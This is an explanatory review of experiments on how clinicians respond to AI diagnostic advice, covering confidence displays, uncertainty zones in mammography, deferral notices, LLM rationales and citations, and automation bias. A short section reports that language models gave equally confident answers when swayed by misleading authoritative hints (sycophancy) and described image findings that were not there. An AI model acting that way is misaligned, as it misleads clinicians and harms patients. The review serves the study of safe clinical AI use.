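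Showing the model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses raised readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, which is unsurprising because that number doesn't distinguish one benign diagnosis from another, or one malignant diagnosis from another. Similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. Readers spent 16.5 seconds on them, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and used them less as the experiment went on.

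When participants disagreed with the model's top diagnosis, they switched to it about half the time (685 of 1,313 disagreements). They were more likely to switch when the model gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. They seem to have responded sensibly to the model's certainty, but the gap may also have been large for lesions where their first answer was plainly wrong and a second look alone would have changed their minds.

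Participants' own certainty, which the researchers inferred from how quickly they answered, also mattered. Experts who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 29.8% of the time when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. They gained 13.4 points from the model on lesions where they had been unsure and nothing on the others. The least experienced participants often switched even when they had been confident.

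The researchers then deliberately swapped the model's probabilities for lesions it had diagnosed correctly, so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The 155 participants had a median gain of 9.5 points with the genuine output and a median loss of 6.3 points with the false output. Every experience group was vulnerable, including the experts.

This was a harsher test than ordinary AI errors would provide, because the swap gave wrong diagnoses the same probabilities that the right ones had received. A useful model tends to assign lower probabilities to its diagnoses when they are wrong. Participants switched more readily when the gap between probabilities was large, which suggests that they would have resisted the errors better if the probabilities had been closer together, but the researchers did not test this.

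In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), class probabilities from a newer model also raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians on the same seven-way task, from 69% to 80%. The assisted clinicians did about as well as the model alone, which scored 81%.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite behaviour in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the lesions.

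When a dermatologist had been wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist ended up with the right answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When the dermatologist had been right and the AI was wrong, the right answer survived in 86% (487 of 569). That sounds like a successful defence against bad advice, but the 86% leaves out the lesions on which the dermatologist had been wrong from the start. The published counts also give accuracy across all lesions:

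| AI's advice | Readings | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| All | 5,352 | 63.9% | 64.9% |

The dermatologists' correction rate was 44%, seven points lower than their rate on the same lesions moments earlier. Their caution also reduced their accuracy, since they would have been right 79% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion.

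The scoring slightly understates how much the AI influenced the dermatologists. Their rating of a malignant lesion counted as correct only if it was above 60, and on average they moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. Someone who started at 50 and saw the AI at 80 would typically move to 53, which still counted as wrong. A smaller change could turn a right answer into a wrong one, since moving from 65 to 60 was enough. This may be why the dermatologists abandoned 14% of their right answers after wrong advice but corrected only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice.

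The AI displayed a confidence rating, but the rating never indicated much uncertainty. The researchers placed it at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the slider, so a "malignant" suggestion always fell between 75 and 85. All five of the AI's errors were therefore shown with confidence, and no case was equivalent to a flagged one. The experiment shows how dermatologists treat advice that always looks fairly certain, but not whether they would have been more willing to believe a rating of 85 if the AI had occasionally given a 55.

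### Polyps and an AI that sometimes gives no answer

Endoscopists must decide during a colonoscopy whether a polyp is a precancerous adenoma. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips of polyps and other lesions, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI's label could change from frame to frame among "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no-prediction" and "analyzing".

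The AI displayed no confidence score, so the endoscopists inferred its confidence, taking a steady label as a sign of high confidence and frequent spells of "no-prediction" as a sign of low confidence. For each lesion, they reported what they thought the AI's diagnosis was and how confident it seemed. The last column of the table covers lesions on which they had disagreed with the AI when making a diagnosis without it.

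| How confident the AI seemed | AI correct | Endoscopist switched to the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| Low | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| High | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 90.9% | 88.8% |

The endoscopists' impressions were well founded, since the AI was right more often when it seemed more certain. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Correct advice multiplied their odds of a right diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. An endoscopist who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right 89% of the time with correct advice and 56% with wrong advice.

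The steep rise in switching is the clearest sign in these experiments that specialists treat an AI's uncertainty as a warning, but it does not prove that the uncertainty caused them to hold back. The endoscopists rated the AI's confidence in the same session as they gave their own diagnosis, so someone who had just decided to follow the AI might have remembered it as more confident. Case difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, as in the breast-ultrasound experiment. Separating these effects requires showing a confidence score on the screen. *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 polyps, designed to test whether a calibrated score improves endoscopists' trust.

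About 65% of the AI's wrong answers came with high or very high apparent confidence (nearly 890 of about 1,370, calculated by multiplying the table's error rates by the number of readings at each level). This is because most of the AI's answers fell at these two levels, even though the error rate there was low. When endoscopists disagreed with the AI at these levels, they gave up their own diagnosis more than four times out of five.

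The table omits the cases most like flagged ones because the researchers asked for a confidence rating only when the endoscopist had perceived a definite diagnosis. On average, endoscopists described the AI's output as uncertain, were unsure of it or had not noticed it for 71 of the 504 lesions. How the researchers scored these 71 also affects their claim that endoscopists and AI together outperformed either alone. The AI was right on 84.9% of the lesions for which endoscopists perceived a diagnosis, compared with the pair's 80.2% on all lesions. The AI's accuracy drops below the pair's, to 72.9%, only if every unclear output counts as an error.

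### Skill, specialty and time

Less skilled clinicians usually gain more from seeing the AI's output. In the 2025 dermatology study with seven probabilities, accuracy rose by 17% among clinicians of low competence, 12% among those of medium competence and 6% among the most competent. Non-expert endoscopists gained more than experts. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports that in the retinopathy study by Sayres and colleagues, general ophthalmologists started at 46.3% accuracy and rose to match the model's 57.9%. Retina specialists started at 62.3% and, with help, began to exceed the model.

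Most of this probably reflects how far below the AI each group started, and it does not show that novices are better at judging when the AI is unsure. The pattern also does not appear in every study. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026), a review, cites a study in which AI raised accuracy by about six points among primary care physicians and about seven among ophthalmology trainees and specialists. Küper's dermatologists gained about one point whether they had more or less than five years' experience.

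Expertise does not reliably protect clinicians against wrong AI advice. More experienced dermatologists in Küper's experiment were harder to mislead, but expert endoscopists lost more accuracy than non-experts when the AI was wrong. Reverberi and colleagues found that the experts were more willing to accept a mistaken "adenoma" diagnosis, and suggest that they were deliberately avoiding the worse error of leaving a precancerous polyp in place. If so, experts respond to how harmful an error would be as well as to how sure the AI seems, and the same low-confidence mark could have different effects on positive and negative findings.

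Specialty seems to matter less than the task and the display. Endoscopists switched in 69% of disagreements and Tschandl's participants in 52%, while Küper's dermatologists switched in about 11% of comparable cases. The two skin experiments differ far more from each other than Tschandl's differs from the colonoscopy result. Tschandl's participants chose among seven diagnoses and saw the model's rating for each. Küper's dermatologists, who averaged 15 years' experience, judged whether lesions were benign or malignant and saw one mark on a slider.

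None of these experiments varied time pressure, which is a serious gap for colonoscopy. Reverberi's endoscopists watched at their own pace, without performing a procedure, and still sometimes failed to notice the AI's output. In a live procedure, they would probably miss more of the flickering that signalled the AI's uncertainty. A steady label would still be easy to see, so time pressure could make endoscopists respond less to the AI's uncertainty without making them less likely to accept its confident errors.

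## Telling mammography readers to ignore the AI on uncertain cases

Reverberi's endoscopists had to work out for themselves when the AI was unsure. A Boston team (Young-Tak Kim, Hyunji Kim, Manisha Bahl and Synho Do) instead tested explicitly advising radiologists to ignore the AI on uncertain mammograms. They presented the study at the RSNA meeting that ended on 3 December 2026, and Hall (2026) reported the results in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. Radiologists found far more cancers with the advice than with ordinary AI, but this may be partly because they were more willing to recall women.

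The software put each mammogram in one of three zones. The AI's positive results counted as reliable in the rule-in zone, as did its negative results in the rule-out zone. Mammograms in the uncertain zone were the flagged cases, and the guidance suggested that radiologists rely on their own assessment for these.

### A large rise in sensitivity

The table includes negative predictive value (NPV), the share of mammograms called normal that really are normal. The last row is a calculation, explained below, that assumes half the mammograms showed cancer.

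| | Radiologists alone | With standard AI | With the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| NPV | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |
| Implied specificity | 76% | 66% | 88% |

Specificity, AUC and the share of positive readings that were correct did not differ significantly from unaided reading. Hall does not give the number of readers or mammograms, the cut-offs between zones or the results for each zone. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, which would fit three readers and 20 cancers, for example, so the study was probably small. Bahl called for larger reader studies.

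The test set must also have contained many cancers. In the screening data that Imaging Technology News reported, radiologists had an NPV of 99.9%, meaning that almost every woman they called healthy was healthy.

Hall's article gives the sensitivity with zones as 95% in the text but 93% in its summary line, and Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, repeated both numbers two days later. The NPV helps to decide between them. If *p* is the share of mammograms with cancer, then

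specificity = (1 − sensitivity) × NPV/(1 − NPV) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Whatever *p* is, specificity was about 1.16 times as high with the zones as without AI if sensitivity was 95%, and 1.62 times as high if sensitivity was 93%. A 1.62-fold increase, such as from 50% to 81%, would be hard to reconcile with the finding of no significant difference, so 95% is much more likely to be right. The formula is only approximate here because the published figures are probably averages across readers.

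### Whether readers simply recalled more women

A radiologist who sees a case marked "uncertain" may recall the woman to be safe. Lowering the threshold for recall raises sensitivity and NPV, even if the radiologist is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

The standard model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve in both healthy women and women with cancer. Under this model, a hypothetical reader with an AUC of 0.85 could find 61.7% of cancers while recalling 12% of healthy women. With a lower threshold, the same reader could find 95% of cancers but would recall 57% of healthy women. In a test set where half the mammograms show cancer, NPV would rise from 70% to 90%. A lower threshold alone could therefore produce most of the improvement in Kim's two headline measures.

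The published figures conflict on whether readers simply lowered their threshold. A lower threshold should have reduced specificity, but the NPV implies that specificity held steady or rose. But if readers had found that many more cancers without extra false alarms, AUC should have risen sharply, from about 0.76 to about 0.98 using the specificities in the table. Kim's team found no significant difference in AUC, as expected if readers had only moved their threshold. A very small study could miss even a large rise, so the figures don't rule out either explanation.

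To settle this, Kim's team would need to publish specificity with confidence intervals for each condition, along with the readers' full range of suspicion scores. In a Dutch study analysed in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), twelve screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, and gave each one a score from 0 to 100 and a decision on recall. With both, researchers can distinguish a change in how well readers rank mammograms from a change in their threshold for recall.

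Results by zone would be even more useful. Readers can't find a cancer by agreeing with the AI that a mammogram is normal, so the rise in sensitivity must have come from the rule-in and uncertain zones. In the uncertain zone, readers had no reliable AI answer to follow. If they found more cancers there without recalling more healthy women, the flag probably led them to look more carefully. If they also recalled more healthy women, they more likely lowered their threshold for recall. Overall specificity could hide those extra recalls if readers recalled fewer healthy women in the rule-out zone.

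### How the zones are set

The study probably used a method that the same team had published in February in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A hospital chooses how reliable each zone must be. If it asks for 95% reliability when ruling out cancer, the software finds the highest score below which at least 95% of women in a local data set are healthy. For ruling cancer in, it finds the lowest score above which at least the chosen percentage have cancer. Scores between the two cut-offs are uncertain.

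The 95% is an average over the whole zone. A woman with a score just under the cut-off is more likely to have cancer than one with a score near zero, but the radiologist sees the same label for both. When a cancer falls in the rule-out zone, the AI has made a confident error, and the radiologist sees an explicit assurance with it. Such errors cannot have done much harm in the RSNA study, since readers missed only 5% of cancers across all zones. But the test set contained many cancers, which would have encouraged readers to keep looking.

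Kim and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them with cancer, using two commercial AI systems. The system with the lower AUC (0.882) could rule out 29.0% of the mammograms without missing a cancer, while the one with the higher AUC (0.928) could rule out only 16.7%.

The radiologists who originally read these mammograms were more than 98% accurate in the strictest rule-in zone, so they had missed few cancers that the label could have helped them find. Their accuracy was lowest in the strictest rule-out zone, where they had often called healthy women suspicious. If the RSNA readers were similar, the AI's confident answers would mainly have prevented false alarms, and most of the extra cancers detected would have been in the uncertain zone. However, the RSNA readers missed 38% of cancers when working alone, so they may have had more to gain from the rule-in label.

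The labels' reliability also depends heavily on how common cancer is. Suppose a hospital sets both cut-offs for 95% reliability on a data set where 40% of women have cancer, then uses them in a screening programme with 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, as in Germany. If the AI's scores are otherwise unchanged, only about one in 2,000 women in the rule-out zone will have cancer. But only about 15% of women in the rule-in zone will have it, even though radiologists will see them labelled "reliable positive". The hospital would have to reset the cut-offs using its own screening data, which would shrink the rule-in zone.

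### Showing a notice without the AI's answer

On an uncertain case, the software could show the AI's answer with a warning, show only a notice that the AI is unsure, or hold the answer back until the radiologist has committed to a first reading. Hall does not report whether the AI's score stayed on the screen for cases in the uncertain zone of Kim's study. This matters because an uncertain answer can pull readers towards it, as happened with the chest X-ray probabilities.

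*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of the notice from that of the answer. The researchers recruited 198 people online, without selecting for medical training, to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that the AI had been too unsure to classify, with 20 photographs randomly assigned to each of four displays. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's best guess was right on exactly half.

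| Participants' accuracy | No notice | Notice that the AI had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| AI's answer shown | about 56% | about 59% |

The bottom row follows from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The notice raised accuracy by about three points, and showing the AI's answer lowered it by two or three.

Random assignment rules out difficulty as the reason the notice helped. The researchers suspect that participants concentrated harder when they saw it, but have no timing data to confirm this. Participants also did not know that the AI had been unsure about every photograph, so they may have assumed that it was confident about the ones without a notice and taken less care with them. In that case, some of the three-point difference would come from participants relying on the absence of a notice.

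When the AI was wrong, participants were right 41.9% of the time if they saw its answer without a notice, and 50.6% of the time on average under the other three displays. The notice therefore seems to have stopped wrong answers from misleading people, but it raised their accuracy only to about chance and could not help them see an animal that was too well hidden.

Hiding the AI's answers on uncertain cases is worthwhile only if enough of them are wrong. Without a notice, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is wrong on 37% of uncertain cases. The AI was wrong on 42% of all the photographs on which it deferred, so showing its answers would have lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. A medical AI may be wrong considerably less often on its uncertain cases, as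 Verboom's was, and hiding its answers would then withhold useful information.

These numbers should not be applied directly to physicians. Two experts who worked with Serengeti photographs also took the test, and both did better with the notice, though the displays affected them somewhat differently from the online participants. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the specific results will hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

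An experiment with clinicians suggests that hiding an AI's uncertain answers reduces the harm from automation bias overall but leads to more false negatives. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 135 AI predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The model's accuracy averaged 91% on 107 of them and 10% on the other 28, which were the ones withheld. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), apparently citing the same experiment, adds that clinicians who knew the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model.

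Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that there was little to find. In breast screening, that would mean more missed cancers, but Kim's readers missed far fewer. The wording could be part of the reason, because "rely on your own assessment" gives the radiologist a task, while a radiologist could easily mistake "no prediction" for a negative result.

### Asking for a first reading

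A radiologist who commits to a reading before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and marked scores of at least 60% with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses, which they could then change.

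The triangle marked suspected findings, not uncertain ones, so findings with scores near 60% are the closest equivalent to flagged cases. The triangle made a big difference to how often radiologists reported them. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of findings with scores of 60–65% but only 20% of those with scores of 55–59%, although the scores were only slightly lower. Those who read the mammogram before seeing the output reported 40% and 25%. Reading first therefore reduced the influence of an uncertain positive result.

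| | AI shown immediately | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows that separate right from wrong advice cover only findings that radiologists rarely disagree on, where the reference standard is most trustworthy. The four-point advantage when the AI was wrong is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

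Radiologists who read first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, which Fogliato and colleagues equate to 5% of the cases where the radiologists had first disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. Taken at face value, the table implies that reading first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings, but reading first might well help on the ones where it was least certain. Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing the order according to the AI's confidence.

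The veterinary radiologists are a better guide to physicians than Bondi's participants, since they interpret X-rays for a living and had a median of nine years' experience. But the experiment was small and somewhat artificial. Five of the 24 radiologists selected did not finish, and the rest had no clinical history and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. A first reading might also add time in a screening clinic, although both groups here averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

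Kim and colleagues recommend asking radiologists for a provisional diagnosis in the rule-in and rule-out zones, so that they don't accept the AI's confident answers too readily. If this step were used only on uncertain cases, radiologists would soon learn that a request meant the AI was uncertain and that no request meant it was confident. Asking for a first reading on every mammogram would avoid this, but radiologists might not accept it. In Fogliato's experiment, those who had to read first rated their willingness to use such a tool at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

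## Readers using a language model that states its confidence

A language model gives its diagnosis in sentences and usually includes reasons for it, so a clinician has more to judge than a percentage or a zone. In an August 2026 paper in *Radiology*, Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and her colleagues studied how radiology readers handle such advice. According to AuntMinnie, readers used the advice better when the model was more confident. But the published accounts don't suggest that the readers saw a confidence rating, so the finding is an association with the model's confidence, not a response to a flag.

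### Ten readers and two language models

Ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases, which included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. The cases came from a Korean teaching series, and each case's author set the reference standard, according to the vendor RT Medical's blog post about the study, *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. Readers worked unaided in the first session and with help from one of two models, assigned at random, in the second. GPT-5 was right on 76% of cases and the older GPT-4o on 27%.

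GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself. AuntMinnie attributes the whole rise in accuracy to the descriptions, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

Readers saw a set of possible diagnoses and the model's rationale. Neither account explains how the researchers measured the model's confidence. The closest equivalent to a flagged case is one where the model had low confidence, but readers may have been able to recognize this only from the tone of the rationale.

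The main outcome was "adequate interaction" between reader and model. AuntMinnie does not define the term. It presumably means accepting the model's correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones, since the study's other results concern readers who rejected correct suggestions or accepted wrong ones.

The odds ratio for adequate interaction was 3.82 for model confidence and 2.06 for reader expertise. If readers handled 60 of 100 low-confidence suggestions well, their odds would be 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 3.82 raises the odds to 5.73, or about 85 of 100 high-confidence suggestions handled well. If less expert readers also had odds of 1.5, multiplying by 2.06 would give about 76 of 100 for more expert readers. These figures are illustrative, because AuntMinnie does not report how large a difference in confidence or expertise each ratio refers to.

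The link between the model's confidence and readers' correct responses could arise even if readers had no idea how sure the model was. If the model is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers and 40% of its low-confidence ones, a reader who accepts 90% of suggestions at random would respond correctly to 74% of the former and 42% of the latter. That is an odds ratio of 3.9, slightly more than Song's team found. The team did adjust for other variables, and if those included whether the suggestion was right, this explanation would be much weaker.

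The model's stated confidence had less effect on experts (odds ratio for the difference, 0.79). RT Medical takes this to mean that specialists are not impressed by emphasis. But if the 0.79 multiplies the original 3.82, the odds ratio for experts is still about 3.0. Experts may also handle low-confidence suggestions better because they recognise more of the errors.

### Persuasive rationales for wrong answers

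Song's team also scored the quality of the model's rationales. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). At these odds ratios, a reader who would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions would reject about 16%, and one who would otherwise accept 50% of wrong suggestions would accept 63%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of five readers had been wrong on their own, but all five were right after seeing the model's answer.

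More expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). If less expert readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions, more expert readers would accept about 35%. The published accounts do not give actual acceptance rates by expertise or separate errors the model made with high stated confidence from those it made with low stated confidence, so we cannot tell from the study how often experts accept a high-confidence error.

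Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (0.80). RT Medical concludes that radiologists should record a hypothesis before consulting the model. That may be good advice, but Song's study didn't test it, because every reader had an unaided session first.

Training made a larger difference among the 20 radiology residents who saw a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of beginners. Advanced residents' median confidence rating for wrong estimates was 1, compared with 3 for beginners, so they seem to have recognised the errors without a warning.

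The evidence on physicians in general is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. But in a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT on six written cases, and those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

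### Confidence expressed in words

Clinicians can compare scores of 60% and 90% more easily than the phrases "likely" and "consistent with". Doctors use such phrases in their notes to record uncertainty and to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looks at how they edit notes that AI has drafted from recorded consultations. Patients and doctors talk in everyday language, where standard clinical hedges are less consistent, so a draft that leaves out "possible" may reflect how people spoke rather than how sure they were.

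A fluent rationale can also make a guess look like an observation. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, gives examples of a model describing findings that are not in the image and reasoning coherently from them to a wrong answer. A clinician who reads only the text cannot tell that the findings are missing from the image.

One remedy is to have the model rate its confidence. *Just how sure are you?* uses a scale from 1 to 10 and discusses showing clinicians only the answers rated above a threshold, such as 6.

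But a model is not always less confident when it is wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) added misleading hints to diagnostic questions. When the hint appeared to come from an authority, the models' average confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Accuracy also fell further than confidence. A radiologist who includes a senior colleague's mistaken opinion in the question could get a confident answer that agrees with it, and a threshold on the model's confidence rating would probably not filter out that answer.

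Even when confidence ratings are informative, clinicians still have to judge whether each answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier user study in which confidence scores made participants' trust better calibrated but not their decisions more accurate, because participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

### Ranked diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning

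A model can express doubt without a confidence rating by listing several possible diagnoses. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared this format with two others in a randomised experiment. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, 20 cases with CT or MRI images. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of these formats, without a confidence label.

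| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

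The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong.

Radiologists followed wrong first diagnoses at least twice as often with the list as with the other formats. This is surprising, since the list is the closest of these formats to hedged advice: it shows that other diagnoses are possible, which should make readers more sceptical of the first. Perhaps radiologists took the list as a sign that the model had already ruled out the alternatives.

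However, the comparison is not quite fair to the list, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong on seven of the 20 cases with the list, compared with five for the single diagnosis and four for step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists might have found some of the additional wrong diagnoses convincing in any format.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is also less certain than the table suggests, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned that way. The benefit remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but it was not significant when Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The earlier trial that put traffic lights on ChatGPT's recommendations is better evidence about warnings, because its physicians saw an explicit mark on each case.

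### Citations as a sign of reliability

Some language models cite sources for their answers, and a doctor may treat a citation as a statement of confidence, although it isn't one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

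Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. An answer without apparent support is therefore the closest equivalent to a flagged case, although the physicians had to identify these cases themselves.

Like Küper's team, Chanda and colleagues looked separately at physicians who started out wrong and got correct advice, and those who started out right and got wrong advice.

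| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's correct answer | Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had been right in 48 of those 92 before they saw its advice, but were right in only 31 afterwards, so the published counts imply a correction rate of 34%. In the 17 cases where physicians gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one, they thought a citation supported the wrong answer in 15.

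Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. They told physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, but a physician who had just been convinced by CORA's answer would probably still be more inclined to see support for it. The contrast in the last column rests on only 48 decisions. It is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the citations may not account for all of it.

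Despite the harm from wrong answers, physicians as a group relied on CORA too little. They would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had accepted every answer. A warning that made them more sceptical in general would have lowered their accuracy. A useful warning would have to single out the wrong answers, especially those with convincing citations.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI's list

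If a model's own confidence is unreliable, physicians could estimate the model's reliability themselves. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. They used AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet and produces a medical history with ten possible diagnoses. Twenty physicians read 20 of these histories, with three minutes for each, and listed up to three diagnoses of their own per case. The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in 10 of the 20 cases.

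Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list contained the right diagnosis. They saw no confidence score or warning. Their diagnostic accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 46% for the ten who did not have to judge the list. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from about 13 points worse to 4 points better).

The physicians were poor at spotting lists that lacked the right diagnosis. They said it was present in 87 of the 100 lists that contained it, but also in 64 of the 100 that did not, more than the 50 expected from random guessing.

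Physicians reached the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases when they had judged the list correctly and in 20.8% when they had not. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that better judgments could therefore improve diagnosis. The causation could easily run the other way, since a physician who already knows the diagnosis can see whether it is on the list.

Having to judge the lists may even have increased trust in the AI. At the end, the physicians who judged them estimated its accuracy at a median of 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, though this difference was not significant either. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest asking a more specific question, such as which findings do not fit the AI's diagnoses, or alerting physicians when they trust the AI too much. They estimate the next trial would need about 158 participants.

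## What mammography readers overlook when the AI marks nothing

Mammography software leaves an image unmarked when it finds nothing suspicious, whereas a language model always gives physicians an answer to judge. In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham reported in *Radiology* that experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they could see its output than when they read alone. The study is good evidence that readers trust the AI when it marks nothing. It doesn't show that flags on other cases would increase that trust, because this AI did not flag its uncertainty.

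### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes a study of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases while the researchers tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI that outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The readers saw no warnings about the AI's reliability, so the closest equivalent to a confident error is a cancer that Lunit did not mark.

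The researchers filled the set with cases that Lunit had actually got wrong: 14 missed cancers and 14 healthy women with false prompts. The other cases were 26 cancers it had marked and six healthy women it had left unmarked.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, healthy women with false prompts | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
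| Length of a fixation, healthy women with false prompts | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links the shorter fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) to the missed cancers. But the abstract links them to false prompts, as do the researchers' comments in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

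Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found ten without the AI but only five or six with it, a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. The difficulty of the images can't explain this, because the same people read the same images both times. Any memory of the first round should have helped them in the second.

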